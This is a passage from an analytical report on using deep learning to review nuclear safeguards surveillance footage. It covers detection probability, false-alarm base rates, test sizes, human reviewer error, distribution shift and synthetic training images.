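Casks used with one reactor design look much alike, so the IAEA could train networks for a whole group of plants. Euratom covers a much more varied set of about 100 power reactors and many other installations. Its inspectors review the footage in a room in Luxembourg. The images are sensitive, so the inspectors cannot hire an outside firm to label them.

The Joint Research Centre has worked for several years on software that reviews surveillance images. *Deep Learning for Video Surveillance Review* (Wolfart, Casado Coscolla and Sequeira, 2022) combined pretrained networks with synthetic images and a few real ones in laboratory tests. *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance Review* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues, 2023) proposed that inspectors label pictures and adjust the model during the review, which gives them control over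 what it learns to find.

*Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting program, Next Generation Model Trainer. Inspectors use it to train a separate model for each camera and each area of interest, rather than one detector for all plants. In each model, a large vision network, already trained on other images, converts a picture into a list of numbers that represents its content. A small classifier then uses those numbers to answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a cask at a particular hatch.

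Only the small classifier needs training, so a limited number of labelled pictures can be enough. Two techniques reduce the number further. With active learning, the software selects the pictures whose labels would help the classifier most, typically those it classifies with the least confidence. It might show the inspector a picture in which a crane half hides the cask rather than another picture of an empty hatch. Label propagation copies the inspector's label to very similar pictures. If the camera took twenty nearly identical pictures of the cask in the decontamination area, the inspector could label them all with one click.

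The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (May 2026) announced that Euratom was introducing the tool at installations across the EU. In the published example, the tool cut the number of events for focused review over six months by 98%, from 700 to 11. For an inspector, that would mean one event every two to three weeks of footage instead of about 27 a week. Training a model is quick, according to the announcement, but testing and validating it with the inspectors takes a long time.

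The centre says the tool still finds everything that matters, but its example does not give the number of real events among the 700, so readers cannot tell whether the list of 11 missed any. The validation campaign that Casado-Coscolla and colleagues ran at the nuclear inspectorates would provide better evidence, because such a test can compare the model's list with what inspectors found themselves.

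A model built for one hatch and one fixed camera doesn't have to work with another plant's lighting or another type of cask. But this design requires many models. The IAEA has nearly 1,400 cameras, and with three areas of interest each it would have to train, validate and update over 4,000 models. It could restrict the tool to the busiest cameras. Six IAEA employees co-wrote the paper, and five of them also worked on the CANDU system, so the two organisations are evidently sharing what they learn.

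The tool also brings back the limitation that VideoZoom was meant to remove. A model for the hatch covers only the hatch, and its training examples show activities that inspectors already recognise. If someone took a container out through a side door, none of the models would have been trained to detect it. Inspectors can address this by drawing an area of interest around every exit or keeping a cruder check on the rest of the image.

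### Searching footage with words

General vision-language models, trained on huge collections of images and text, may make much of this labelling unnecessary. They convert pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture and an accurate description of it have similar embeddings. An inspector could type "a cask hanging from a crane", and the software would rank all 20,000 pictures by how similar their embeddings were to that of the phrase. To search for ladders near the pool, the inspector would only need to change the text, whereas a conventional detector would need new training pictures.

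The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025) reports on a January 2025 workshop at which 30 outside experts advised the safeguards department. It rules out replacing inspectors with AI, but suggests exploring whether models that can give useful results with few or no labelled examples could detect unexpected movements in surveillance data. For well-defined tasks, it recommends small models because they are more transparent and sometimes perform better.

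Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, another US government laboratory, have since tried the idea on images resembling those from safeguards cameras. For *FatCat*, Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026) recorded the images during a training exercise, ran the object detection overnight and presented the results to the participants on the last day. They also built tools for searching the footage using embeddings. The participants liked being able to type their own prompts, which suggests that the software is convenient, but they could not tell from a presentation how many events a search had missed.

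Some of what inspectors need may also be hard to specify in words. To detect "a cask enters the pool", the model has to connect pictures taken minutes apart to distinguish an entry from an exit. "Anything unusual" is harder still, because what is unusual depends on the plant. General models are also useful for speeding up the training of smaller ones. In 2024, Smartt and colleagues used a general model called Grounding DINO to draw boxes around drums automatically. It was too slow to run on their robot and often drew the boxes badly, but it saved a lot of labelling.

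### Image analysis during a visit

Inspecta, the assistant that Smartt and colleagues are developing at Sandia, uses some of the same techniques to help inspectors check seals at the plant. The inspector scans the paper list of seals and containers beforehand, and the phone converts it to text. In the storage area, the inspector asks Inspecta for a seal examination and points the phone's camera at the container. One neural network locates the text in the image and a second reads the characters. The app then compares the seal and container numbers with the list and ticks them off. Everything runs on the phone because the team assumes there is no internet or mobile connection inside the facility.

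The robot, a commercial model called Spot, has a harder task. It must find a container in an unfamiliar room, walk to it and locate the seal. It must then work out which direction the seal faces so that the camera on its arm can photograph the number straight on. To determine the direction, the software separates the seal from the rest of the scene and fits a three-dimensional model of a seal to depth-sensor measurements.

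The object detector is YOLOv5, which the team trained first on photographs of everyday objects, then on a collection of over a million synthetic images of uranium cylinders, drums and other containers, and finally on pictures of drums and seals from Sandia's test area. In 2024 the team was testing the robot there on 55-gallon drums and had tried the method for finding the seal's orientation only on simulated sensor data. The robot could not yet tug on a seal, as inspectors do.

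Reading a seal is much easier for software than searching surveillance footage. The seal is at arm's length and its number should be on a list, so if the phone misreads a digit, the mismatch shows up while the inspector is still there. If software overlooks a cask among 20,000 pictures, there is no mismatch to reveal the error. Good results with seals would therefore be weak evidence of how well software reviews footage.

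The same caution applies to safety inspections of spent-fuel containers. In *Automated detection of corrosion in used nuclear fuel dry storage canisters*, Papamarkou, Guy and colleagues (2020) proposed using image recognition to find rust, pits and cracks in the steel canisters that hold fuel inside many dry-storage casks. The United States had about 3,200 of these canisters at the time and expected to need more than 10,000 by 2050. They are hard for people to inspect because radiation is high and the gap around each canister is less than 10 centimetres wide.

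The team cut 166 photographs of deliberately flawed steel specimens into 37,719 small tiles, labelled each as corroded or intact, and trained three versions of a convolutional network on part of the set. The networks found 75% to 83% of the corroded test tiles and wrongly flagged 2% to 3% of the intact ones.

Even a false-alarm rate of 2.9% per tile is too high if a single flagged tile is enough to count a photograph as corroded. Each photograph yielded about 227 tiles, so an intact surface would have six or seven false alarms on average. The researchers therefore counted a photograph as corroded only if the number of flagged tiles exceeded a threshold, which was 13 for one of the networks. With this rule, the three networks classified 94% to 97% of the 33 test photographs correctly. Two of them each missed one of the 17 corroded photographs. The third missed none but raised false alarms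 on two of the 16 intact ones. The threshold works well for widespread corrosion, but a short early crack might cover only a few tiles, and the photograph would then count as intact.

Papamarkou and colleagues hope the method will partly replace on-site human inspection and so reduce inspectors' exposure to radiation. Fei, Manning and colleagues (2024) worked on a similar problem at power plants, where engineers watch long inspection videos for brief signs of a defect. Both kinds of inspection check the condition of equipment, not whether nuclear material is missing.

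## How reliable detection is measured

Anyone deciding whether to trust surveillance software needs three numbers. Detection probability is the chance that the system finds a particular kind of event if one happens. The false-alarm rate is how often it raises an alarm when nothing relevant has happened. Time to detection is the delay between an event and an inspector learning of it. A more sensitive setting finds more events but also produces more false alarms, and if these create a long queue, the inspector learns of real events later.

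Developers publish accuracy per image, mean average precision or hours of work saved more often than the probability of detecting a diversion. These are easier to measure, but none of them gives that probability.

### The IAEA's detection goals

The IAEA has long used detection probabilities to decide how many items its inspectors should measure. In the early 1980s, it aimed for a detection probability of 90–95%, with a false-alarm probability below 5%. Its 2001 glossary gave two levels of detection probability, 90% as "high" and 20% as "low". The current edition, published in 2022, adds a medium level of 50% and suggests a false-alarm probability of about 1%. A false alarm here is a statistical test that wrongly indicates missing material, which is much more serious than software mistaking a shadow for a cask.

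The sample size is n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up, where N is the number of items, β is the probability the agency will accept of missing the diversion, and D is the number of items a state would have to falsify to obtain the amount in question.

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 fuel assemblies from a light-water reactor. Each contains at most about half a significant quantity of plutonium, so a state would have to replace at least two with dummies to obtain one significant quantity. To have a 90% chance of picking at least one dummy, inspectors would have to check 684 assemblies. For a 50% chance they would need to check 293, and for 20% only 106. This is partly why the agency would rather maintain continuity of knowledge than measure again.

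The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every dummy they check. The glossary therefore distinguishes selection probability, the chance of picking a falsified item, from identification probability, the chance that measuring that item shows it is falsified. If measurements identified only nine in ten of the dummies checked, checking 684 assemblies would give a detection probability of about 85%.

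The IAEA had no comparable figure for cameras. It wrote in the early 1980s that there was "no satisfactory method" for quantifying what containment and surveillance add, and that it therefore could not calculate an overall detection probability for a plant that relied on both accounting and cameras. The 2022 glossary offers a way to approach the problem because it also applies the two probabilities to events. Selection then depends on how often inspectors look and how long the evidence lasts. For a camera, selection would mean taking a picture while the cask is in view, and identification would mean that the software or the reviewer recognises it.

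In the 2001 glossary, the goal was to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium or unirradiated plutonium within one month. The goal was three months for both materials in irradiated fuel and one year for material such as low-enriched uranium. The agency could allow longer in states where it had found no sign of undeclared material or activities. In the early 1980s, inspectors examined film from spent-fuel pools every two to three months to meet the detection goal. Software that processes images as they arrive could shorten the delay to hours if somebody checks the alarms promptly.

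The IAEA now sets its targets state by state. A target can be a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. The agency keeps the plans for individual states internal, so outsiders cannot check whether a tool is good enough for a particular plant.

### From one picture to a diversion

Accuracy per image is the least informative of the usual measures. If two pictures in 20,000 show a cask, software that never raises an alarm classifies 99.99% of the pictures correctly but misses both that show one.

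Recall per image is more useful, but it can differ greatly from recall per event. Suppose a camera takes a picture every ten minutes and a cask is in view for four minutes. There is a 40% chance that a picture shows the cask, so a detector that recognises 95% of the casks in its pictures would find only 38% of such events. If the cask stays in view for an hour, the camera takes six pictures of it. A detector that misses the cask in one picture in five would miss it in all six only about once in 16,000 events, as long as the misses are independent. But if a parked crane hides the cask in one picture, it will probably hide it in the others too. If every miss extended to all six pictures, the detector would miss one event in five.

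The mean average precision of 92.9% that Thomas and colleagues reported in 2021 is also a score for individual pictures. The pictures came from a collection of cask images, not from months of ordinary footage, so the score does not indicate how many false alarms an inspector would face in a week. Because the team chose the test pictures at random, some may have shown the same cask in the same place as a training picture taken ten minutes earlier, which would make the test easier than real use.

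Workload saved doesn't measure detection at all, since software that deleted all the footage would save 100% of the work.

Recall per event measures only one of the steps needed to detect a diversion. The material has to pass through the camera's view, the software has to flag the event, and the inspector has to realise that nobody declared it. If the chances of these were 90%, 95% and 95%, the probability of detection would be about 81%. If seal checks independently caught half of such diversions, the combined probability would rise to about 91%. Independence is a generous assumption, though, because a state that had found a way around the camera would probably have thought about the seals too.

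### Why most alarms are false

Even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when there are many pictures. If 1,300 cameras, slightly fewer than the IAEA has, each took a picture every ten minutes, they would produce 187,200 pictures a day. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per picture would mean about 187 false alarms a day. Dismissing them at two minutes each would take one person over six hours a day.

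At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, each camera would produce about one false alarm a week. That workload seems manageable for an agency with hundreds of safeguards staff, and software can reduce it by grouping alarms from consecutive pictures into one event. At a rate of 1%, there would be ten times as many false alarms, and the agency would need about eight people working full-time to review them.

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common the events are, known as the base rate. In a second illustration, one review period in 10,000 contains an undeclared movement. The detector has a recall of 95% and raises a false alarm in 1% of the periods without such a movement. Over a million periods, the results would be:

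| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared movement | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No undeclared movement | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, a precision of about 0.9%. Detecting every real event at the same false-alarm rate would raise precision only to about 1%, while reducing false alarms tenfold would raise it to nearly 9%.

A detector with a precision of 0.9% is still useful, because inspectors would examine about 10,000 periods instead of a million and find 95 of the 100 movements. However, each alarm would be very weak evidence against the state. The IAEA is suitably cautious here. According to its glossary, inspectors ultimately resolve an anomaly in surveillance or seals by verifying the material itself.

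The one-in-10,000 figure is invented, and nobody knows the real base rate. Detection probability does not depend on the base rate, because it is the chance of detecting a diversion if a state does divert material. The IAEA can therefore set a goal of 90% without estimating how likely any government is to cheat. Such estimates would be politically awkward for an organisation that is supposed to treat its members alike.

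### How many events a test needs

A detector that misses nothing in a test may still have a substantial miss rate if the test was small. If its true miss rate is p, the probability that it detects all n independent events in a test is (1 − p)^n. The largest miss rate that would produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which statisticians use as an upper bound with 95% confidence. For large n, this bound is close to 3/n.

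The table gives the number of events needed to rule out various miss rates, as an illustration of the formula.

| To show that the miss rate is below | Events needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

To show a miss rate below 1%, testers would need 299 events if the system missed none, but 473 if it missed one.

Matching the IAEA's "high" level of 90% would take only 29 events, which is a realistic test, but the events have to be independent. Twenty pictures of one cask in the decontamination area count as roughly one event, and five trips by the same cask under the same lights might too.

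These bounds help in judging the Joint Research Centre's statement that its tool, which cut 700 events to 11 in the published example, still finds everything that matters. Even if all 11 were real and inspectors had checked the other 689 and found nothing, the miss rate could be as high as 24%. If only five of the 11 were real, it could be as high as 45%. The tool may be far better than that, but the example can't show it. No finite test could show the "complete reliability" promised in the announcement.

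Results from the validation campaign by Casado-Coscolla and colleagues are harder to interpret because the tool uses a separate model for each camera and area of interest. If a campaign tested 100 models on three events each and found no misses, the 300 events would show that the average miss rate was below about 1%. For any single model, three events would show only that the miss rate was below 63%. The campaign could therefore overlook a bad model at an important hatch, and a state would need only one such model to evade detection. Events that inspectors labelled during training also cannot count towards the test.

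Waiting for enough events at each camera would take too long. If a camera recorded 11 relevant events every six months, collecting 300 would take almost 14 years, and by then the operator would probably have changed the casks or the lighting. Testers therefore have to either stage events or combine results from similar cameras, which requires judging which cameras are similar.

### Substitutes for real diversions

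The difficulty is greater for diversions, because there are almost no recorded examples. The IAEA wrote in the early 1980s that it had never had to report one in twenty years of safeguards. In 1982 it carried out almost 1,700 inspections at about 500 facilities and found numerous anomalies, most of them minor and usually due to printing errors, problems of interpretation, measurement errors or instrument failures. The agency took the number of anomalies as an indication of how much the system could detect. This is rather weak evidence, because errors like these are not deliberately hidden. The concealment methods listed in the glossary include tampering with surveillance, falsifying records and replacing fuel with dummies.

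Footage of transfers that operators have declared is the most readily available substitute for footage of real diversions. The operator's log gives the date of each transfer, so testers have a record of it even if nobody noticed the cask. Declared transfers are a fair substitute if a diversion would look the same, for example if a state added one undeclared trip to a busy period of cask loading. They provide little information about how well the software would detect a smaller container, a cask under a tarpaulin or a removal through a side door. A test on declared transfers therefore measures how well the software recognises routine movements, and the result is probably an upper limit on its performance against a state trying to avoid detection.

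Testers sometimes use the inspectors' own reports as the answer key, which can make software look better than it is. Suppose there were 100 real events and the inspectors found 80. Software that found the same 80 would score 100% despite missing 20. If it also found some of the other 20, those would count as false alarms until somebody checked them again. A second, independent reviewer would catch some of the errors that the software and the inspectors share, but would also tend to miss events that are hard to see.

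Staged events solve this problem because the testers know exactly what happened. They can also choose unusual containers, routes and times. Examples include the training exercise that Puyleart and colleagues recorded and the Sandia tests in which drums stood in for casks. Staged events can be unrealistic, however, because a drum in a test hall differs from a cask in a working plant, and staging them at the plant requires the operator's time and consent. Moving one real cask can take one to two weeks, so staging 300 complete transfers is impractical. Shorter scenes with an empty cask, filmed by the plant's own cameras at their normal interval, would be a reasonable compromise.

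A good test would mix staged scenes into ordinary footage without telling the reviewers where they were. Someone other than the software's developers should devise the scenes, because developers are likely to think of cases they have already prepared for. Even then, the result is an average over the scenes in the test, whereas a state trying to evade detection would choose the method most likely to succeed.

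Computer-generated images are cheaper still. Sandia's *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards* describes Limbo, a set of real and artificial images of uranium hexafluoride containers. Its creators made it because public pictures of such objects are rare, and they used validation experiments to improve the images during development. Artificial images seem more useful for training than for a final test, because a detector that succeeds on them may only have learned to recognise the rendering. Failures on them still show developers that something needs fixing.

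### What safeguards specialists recommend

*Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation* (Anderson, Stewart and colleagues, 2023), by a team from four US national laboratories, describes problems with the standard method of testing, in which developers set aside a random part of their data and test the finished model on it. A random sample of nuclear data may contain few or none of the rare events that matter. Developers also tend to return to the same test data after each change, so information about the test leaks into the design and the final score comes out too high. The obvious remedy is a test set that the developers never see, but for surveillance images this means using up scarce events on a single evaluation.

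The team also warns against relying on one measure. In its comparison of three ways to express a language model's uncertainty when sorting scientific abstracts by discipline, accuracy varied only from 67.3% to 68.7%. But the share of cases in which the model's set of plausible answers included the correct one ranged from 70.4% to 83.3%. That share would matter much more than accuracy to an analyst who wanted a short list of possibilities.

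Checking how a model reaches its answers can help but can also mislead. Researchers at Oak Ridge, one of the four laboratories, were classifying spectrograms, which are pictures of how a signal's frequencies change over time. Experts expected a good model to rely on vertical stripes in these pictures. A network trained on everyday photographs sometimes relied on the stripes while misclassifying the spectrograms as curtains.

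Anderson and colleagues recommend continuing to monitor a model after it enters service, for instance by watching for shifts in its confidence scores. Such shifts can reveal that the footage has changed, but not how many events the model is missing. To estimate that number, the agency would have to keep testing the model with known events, or have inspectors review a random sample of the pictures the software discarded. The sample would need to be large to include anything as rare as an undeclared movement.

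Experts at the IAEA's 2025 workshop on AI also called for rigorous validation and for quality checks on the software's output throughout its life. They suggested that the agency build its own benchmarks for analysing satellite images under safeguards conditions. A shared, confidential benchmark for surveillance footage would be at least as valuable, since outsiders cannot collect the data. The IAEA already requires equipment to be authorised before use, which is meant to provide assurance that the results can support verification effectively. The glossary's definition of authorisation includes no minimum detection probability, so the miss rate of deep learning at the Canadian reactors cannot be inferred from its authorisation alone.

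In the wider debate about how to measure the effectiveness of safeguards as a whole, Goodman, Adams and Lockwood (2019) argue in *Performance Targets for Safeguards Effectiveness at the State Level* that the IAEA must base its targets on genuine measures of effectiveness. The three US officials want the agency to be able to check afterwards whether it met its goals and to show that it treats states fairly. In *The Role of Performance Targets in Safeguards*, Lockwood, Gazze and Goodman include the probability of timely detection among such measures. By that standard, the number of cameras reviewed or hours saved would be a poor target, because both could rise while detection got worse.

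Lockwood and colleagues accept that nobody can quantify the detection of secret facilities in the same way. They suggest judging instead whether the IAEA has diligently followed up signs of undeclared activity. In *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities*, Arno (2022) expects such targets to specify how often the agency carries out particular analyses and, where possible, visits.

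### Comparison with human reviewers

Supporters of automated review can reply that software only has to be better than a tired inspector on the ten-thousandth picture. Research on other kinds of visual search gives this argument considerable support. Sandia National Laboratories (2014) reviewed studies of visual inspection going back to the 1950s and found that error rates of 20–30% were common.

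Rare targets are especially easy to miss. In one laboratory experiment, people searching for tools among other objects missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013) that training doesn't remove the problem. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, which used millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport security, describes the detection of extremely rare items as "disturbingly poor". The usual explanation, which Cox summarises in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (2026), is that people who seldom find a target demand stronger evidence before reporting one and give up sooner on pictures that seem empty.

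None of these studies measured inspectors reviewing nuclear surveillance footage. Inspectors may miss fewer targets than the participants did, because a cask is much larger and easier to recognise than a knife in a suitcase. They can also go back to earlier pictures, and in another experiment people caught mistakes when they could correct their last answer. But inspectors may miss more because undeclared movements are far rarer than the targets in the 1% condition. A miss rate of 20–30% is therefore only a plausible guess for inspectors.

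If inspectors do miss 20% of events, software could show that it misses fewer by finding all 14 events in a test of 14, which is much easier than proving a miss rate below 1%. But this is the right comparison only if the software works alone. In assisted review, inspectors see only what the software has flagged, so its misses add to theirs. If the software finds 95% of events and the inspector recognises 80% of those, together they find 76%, which is worse than the 80% an inspector finds by looking at everything. The inspector would have to recognise just over 84% of the flagged events to break even. That may well happen, because a short list is less tiring to review and real events are less rare in it.

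A direct trial could settle the question. Two groups of inspectors would review the same footage containing hidden staged events, one group using the existing motion filter and the other using the new software. The testers would record how many events each group found and how long it took.

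## When conditions differ from the training data

Even a well-designed trial measures the software only under the conditions of the trial. The result may not hold a year later if the plant has replaced its lamps, moved a camera or bought a different type of cask. Such changes can cause distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use. The software itself has not changed, so nobody has an obvious reason to test it again.

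### Three kinds of change

The pictures may look different from those in the training data. New lamps alter the colours and shadows, and a technician who cleans a camera may leave it pointing a few degrees to one side, so that the hatch is no longer inside the outline an inspector drew around it. Gastelum and colleagues planned to test PredNet, the network that predicts the next picture, on greyscale images and on containers with a new appearance or in a new place.

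A longer interval between pictures has less effect on an object detector, which processes each picture separately, than on a network that uses several pictures in order. A network trained on pictures taken three minutes apart may have learned that a cask appears in two or three pictures between the hatch and the pool. At ten-minute intervals, the cask may appear in only one picture or none. *Detecting Abnormal Operations in Concentrated Solar Power Plants from Irregular Sequences* (2024) presents a method for finding anomalies in thermal images that arrive at irregular intervals. Its developers ran it on five months of new images from a solar plant, and the results helped the plant's maintenance staff. Missing a fault in a solar plant is far less serious than missing a diversion, but the work suggests that software can be designed to handle irregular timing.

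The frequency of events can also change, even if each picture looks the same. During a refuelling outage, when the operator shuts down the reactor and moves fuel, there may be more activity in a week than in the previous six months. At the 95% recall and 1% false-alarm rate used in the earlier illustration, about 91% of alarms are real if one period in ten contains a cask movement, but only about 9% are if one in 1,000 does. An inspector who learned to trust the alarms during a busy month would therefore trust them far too much when cask movements are rare.

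Confidence scores have the same weakness. Developers often train a classifier on equal numbers of pictures with and without a container. If its scores are accurate for that mixture, a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that a container is present. In footage where only 1% of pictures show a container, the same score means a chance of about 8%. Developers can correct for this if they know how common containers are in the new footage. During an outage, extra workers and temporary equipment usually change the look of the hall as well, so correcting for frequency alone may not be enough.

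Finally, the meaning of an event can change. If a plant has always used a certain white container for tools and then starts putting fuel samples in it, the software will still label the container correctly, but an inspector can no longer ignore it. A new cask type may both look different and follow a different procedure. For example, it might skip the decontamination area, so the old sequence of events would no longer describe a complete trip. Image analysis cannot reveal that a familiar container now holds something else, so the IAEA has to learn that from the operator's declarations and its own inspections.

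### Why failures can pass unnoticed

A typical classifier gives every picture a score between zero and one and has no separate output for "unlike anything in the training data". The score comes from a weighted sum of features the network extracts, such as curved edges. An unfamiliar object with very strong curves can produce a higher score than a real container, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the picture resembles the training examples.

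*Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards* reports that Sandia's object detectors frequently drew boxes around people and labelled them as uranium hexafluoride containers. An inspector would spot this mistake at once. A missed container is harder to notice, because a detector that fails to recognise a new cask draws no box, just as it draws none when the hall is empty.

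If the software raises fewer alarms after a change at the plant, it may have fewer shadows to mistake for casks, or it may no longer recognise the casks. Managers who judge the software by hours saved will see an improvement in either case.

### Why examples are scarce

The usual way to make a model more robust is to train it on more varied examples, but these are hard to get for nuclear facilities. The IAEA keeps its footage confidential, and the plants' owners and governments may have commercial or security reasons to keep theirs private. The Sandia team adds that some old images have been lost because their file formats became obsolete, their data was corrupted or they were never digitised. Other useful images have never existed because the technologies they would show are feasible but not widely adopted.

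Some types of plant are also rare. *Reducing the Feature Distance between Real and Synthetic Data* (2025), another Sandia study, counts only three reprocessing facilities in the world for light-water reactor fuel. Developers who train a model on two of them can test it on only one other.

New reactor designs have no footage before they start up, and their fuel may look nothing like a conventional assembly. A pebble-bed reactor uses balls of fuel about the size of a tennis ball, which move through the core while the reactor runs. In some molten-salt reactors the fuel is dissolved in a liquid, so there are no fuel items for a camera to count. A detector trained on casks could still be useful wherever these plants load waste into casks, but inspectors would have to decide which other events to look for. World Nuclear News' *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role* recommends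 planning safeguards into novel designs as early as possible, which reduces the risk of expensive alterations later. Early planning could also give developers drawings they can use to produce artificial training images, although drawings do not show how people will work in the finished hall.

Uneven data can become a political problem. Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and its Convergence with Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards*, argues that without enough real data from the IAEA's member states, nobody can be sure that AI surveillance will perform reliably in all of them. Many states without nuclear weapons already regard the NPT as unfair because it allows five countries to keep theirs. If a detector worked well on the reactors of a few countries that had supplied footage, other states might face more false alarms or less effective checks because their plants looked different.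 Kim recommends joint research and data-sharing agreements under the IAEA. This seems sensible, but states would have to share images that they consider sensitive.

### One model per camera or one for all

A model for one camera and one area of interest, as in the European tool of Casado-Coscolla and colleagues, has an easier task than a general detector. The hatch is always in the same place and the background hardly changes, so a few labelled pictures may cover most of what normally happens there.

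A model trained only on pictures from a single camera has had no practice with anything else. Those pictures may all have the same lighting, so the model may come to depend on it. When the lamps change, inspectors may have to label new pictures and test the model again for every affected camera. A new plant would have no working model until it had produced some footage.

Thomas and colleagues wanted to put general models into the IAEA's review software. Such a model could be available from the first day, and varied training data should make it less likely to rely on one plant's lamps or walls. However, the 92.9% score in their 2021 test mostly measures how well the detector handles new pictures from cameras it was trained on. The team split the pictures at random, so most of the 23 cameras would have supplied both training and test pictures. The test was not designed to show how well a general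 model would work at a new plant.

A fairer test of a general model would leave a whole facility out of the training data. With five facilities, developers could train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each had been the test facility once. An agency that has to rely on the model everywhere would learn more from the lowest of the five scores than from the average. Even so, five facilities are a small sample of the world's nuclear facilities.

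Experience with ordinary video also suggests that performance will vary. *Semi-Supervised Object Labeling on Video Data* describes using a YOLO detector trained on everyday objects to start labelling footage automatically. The detector's accuracy varied from camera to camera, so the developers added groups of small classifiers that vote on which labels to keep, and some human checking.

The two approaches can be combined, as in the European tool, which already uses a large, general vision network with small local classifiers. This seems the best arrangement for now, but if the large network represents dark or blurred pictures poorly, every local classifier built on it may have trouble with them.

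### Training on artificial containers

Limbo, Sandia's collection of container images, has about a million artificial pictures and several hundred real photographs. It mainly shows two groups of steel cylinders for uranium hexafluoride. Type 30B cylinders are 30 inches in diameter and carry uranium enriched to at most 5%, while the 48-inch types hold natural or depleted uranium.

The team built three-dimensional models of the cylinders from published technical standards and gave them various coats of paint, scratches and rust. It placed them either in panoramic photographs of real places, which also supplied realistic lighting, or in a computer model of an oil refinery. Software then randomly chose the number and position of the cylinders, the camera angle and the lighting, and produced a picture. Because the software had the position of every object, it could label each pixel automatically.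 People find the pictures convincing. Visitors to the project's web page, *Limbo Data*, are asked to guess which of three pictures is real, although all three are synthetic.

Neural networks trained on the artificial pictures did much worse with real photographs. In the main classification experiment, the team trained two sets of ten networks to recognise 30B cylinders. The training pictures without a cylinder showed only empty backgrounds for one set, and similar objects such as propane tanks and beer kegs, which the researchers call distractors, for the other. The table gives the approximate averages on real photographs, and its last two columns convert them into errors per 100 photographs that show a cylinder.

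| Training pictures without a cylinder | Precision | Recall | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty backgrounds | 28% | 50% | 50 | about 130 |
| Distractors | 58% | 35% | 65 | about 25 |

Training with distractors removed most of the false alarms, but the networks then missed nearly two-thirds of the cylinders. For safeguards, the additional misses could easily matter more than the reduction in false alarms. The team compared the training methods only at a threshold of 0.5, so it is hard to tell which was better overall. Lowering the threshold for the networks trained with distractors would have recovered some of the missed cylinders but also produced more false alarms.

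In a separate check, networks trained and tested on artificial pictures of 48-inch cylinders had a precision above 87% and a recall above 85%. The gap between these figures and the results for real photographs is not an exact measure of the loss, because the cylinders were different and the 48-inch types may be easier to recognise, but it is too large to dismiss. Careful tuning might have narrowed it, since the team was looking for faults in its images and did not try to get the best performance from the networks.

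On real photographs, object detectors had about the same precision as the classifiers and considerably higher recall. They improved when the training pictures included rows of cylinders, as in a real storage yard, as well as single ones. Adding distractors did not improve them further. The researchers suspect that when a distractor partly hid a cylinder, the detector learned features of the wrong object.

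The reasons for the gap are disputed. In *But it Looks so Real!*, Gastelum, Shead and Marshall blame the networks more than the pictures, because people easily recognise the artificial cylinders. Their most surprising evidence comes from an earlier experiment with remote manipulator arms, which workers use to handle radioactive material from behind a shield. When the team kept the artificial arms but replaced the panoramic backgrounds with ordinary photographs of industrial sites, accuracy on real images fell. It fell further when the backgrounds were plain colours or random noise.

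Gastelum and colleagues argue that the change should have had no effect, because they chose the backgrounds at random, so no background was more likely than another to appear with an arm. The explanation may be simpler than a general flaw in computer vision. The panoramas had also lit the arms, so the lighting on each arm matched the scene behind it. An arm placed against an ordinary photograph would have had slightly mismatched lighting. If the training pictures without an arm had no such mismatch, a network could have learned to detect the mismatch instead of the arm, which would not help it with real photographs.

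The researchers are right that such shortcuts are dangerous in safeguards, whatever their cause. People can usually recognise a cylinder in a new setting after seeing one example, but developers cannot produce training pictures of every possible setting and distractor.

The 2025 Sandia study narrowed the gap by selecting the artificial pictures more carefully. The researchers passed real and artificial pictures through the pretrained network VGG-16 and recorded the activity in one of its last layers. They grouped pictures with similar activity and trained on the artificial ones that fell into the same groups as real photographs. They also added noise like that from a camera sensor and dropped pictures in which the container was too small. Each change improved the recognition of 48-inch cylinders in real photographs.

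This method still needs real images to guide the selection. If developers also used those images for the final test, the score would be too high. Artificial images are probably most useful as an intermediate step, as in the training of Sandia's inspection robot. The value of adding real images is uncertain. Wolfart and colleagues had promising laboratory results from combining artificial images with a few real ones, but in an earlier Sandia experiment, a small number of real images made little difference.

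### From test photographs to a fixed camera

The performance losses in the Limbo experiments are probably larger than they would be with an established surveillance camera. The real photographs came from many sources, with different backgrounds, distances and angles. An IAEA camera records the same hall from the same position for years, so a model trained on its footage would encounter far less variation. The networks tested are also several years old. Newer vision-language models, such as those that Puyleart and colleagues used to search footage, may be less affected by a change of lighting, although their training data probably contains few pictures from inside a reprocessing plant.

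The Limbo results are more relevant to a camera at a new plant, where developers may have only artificial pictures or footage from elsewhere to train on. A stable scene is less helpful there because an object that confuses the detector, such as a pipe behind the hatch, will be in every picture and can turn an occasional error into a constant one.

A model might also work well for three years and then fail on the day the operator introduces a new type of cask. An average over the three years would hide the failure, and inspectors would particularly want to see the first trip with a new type of cask.

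### Detecting and managing change

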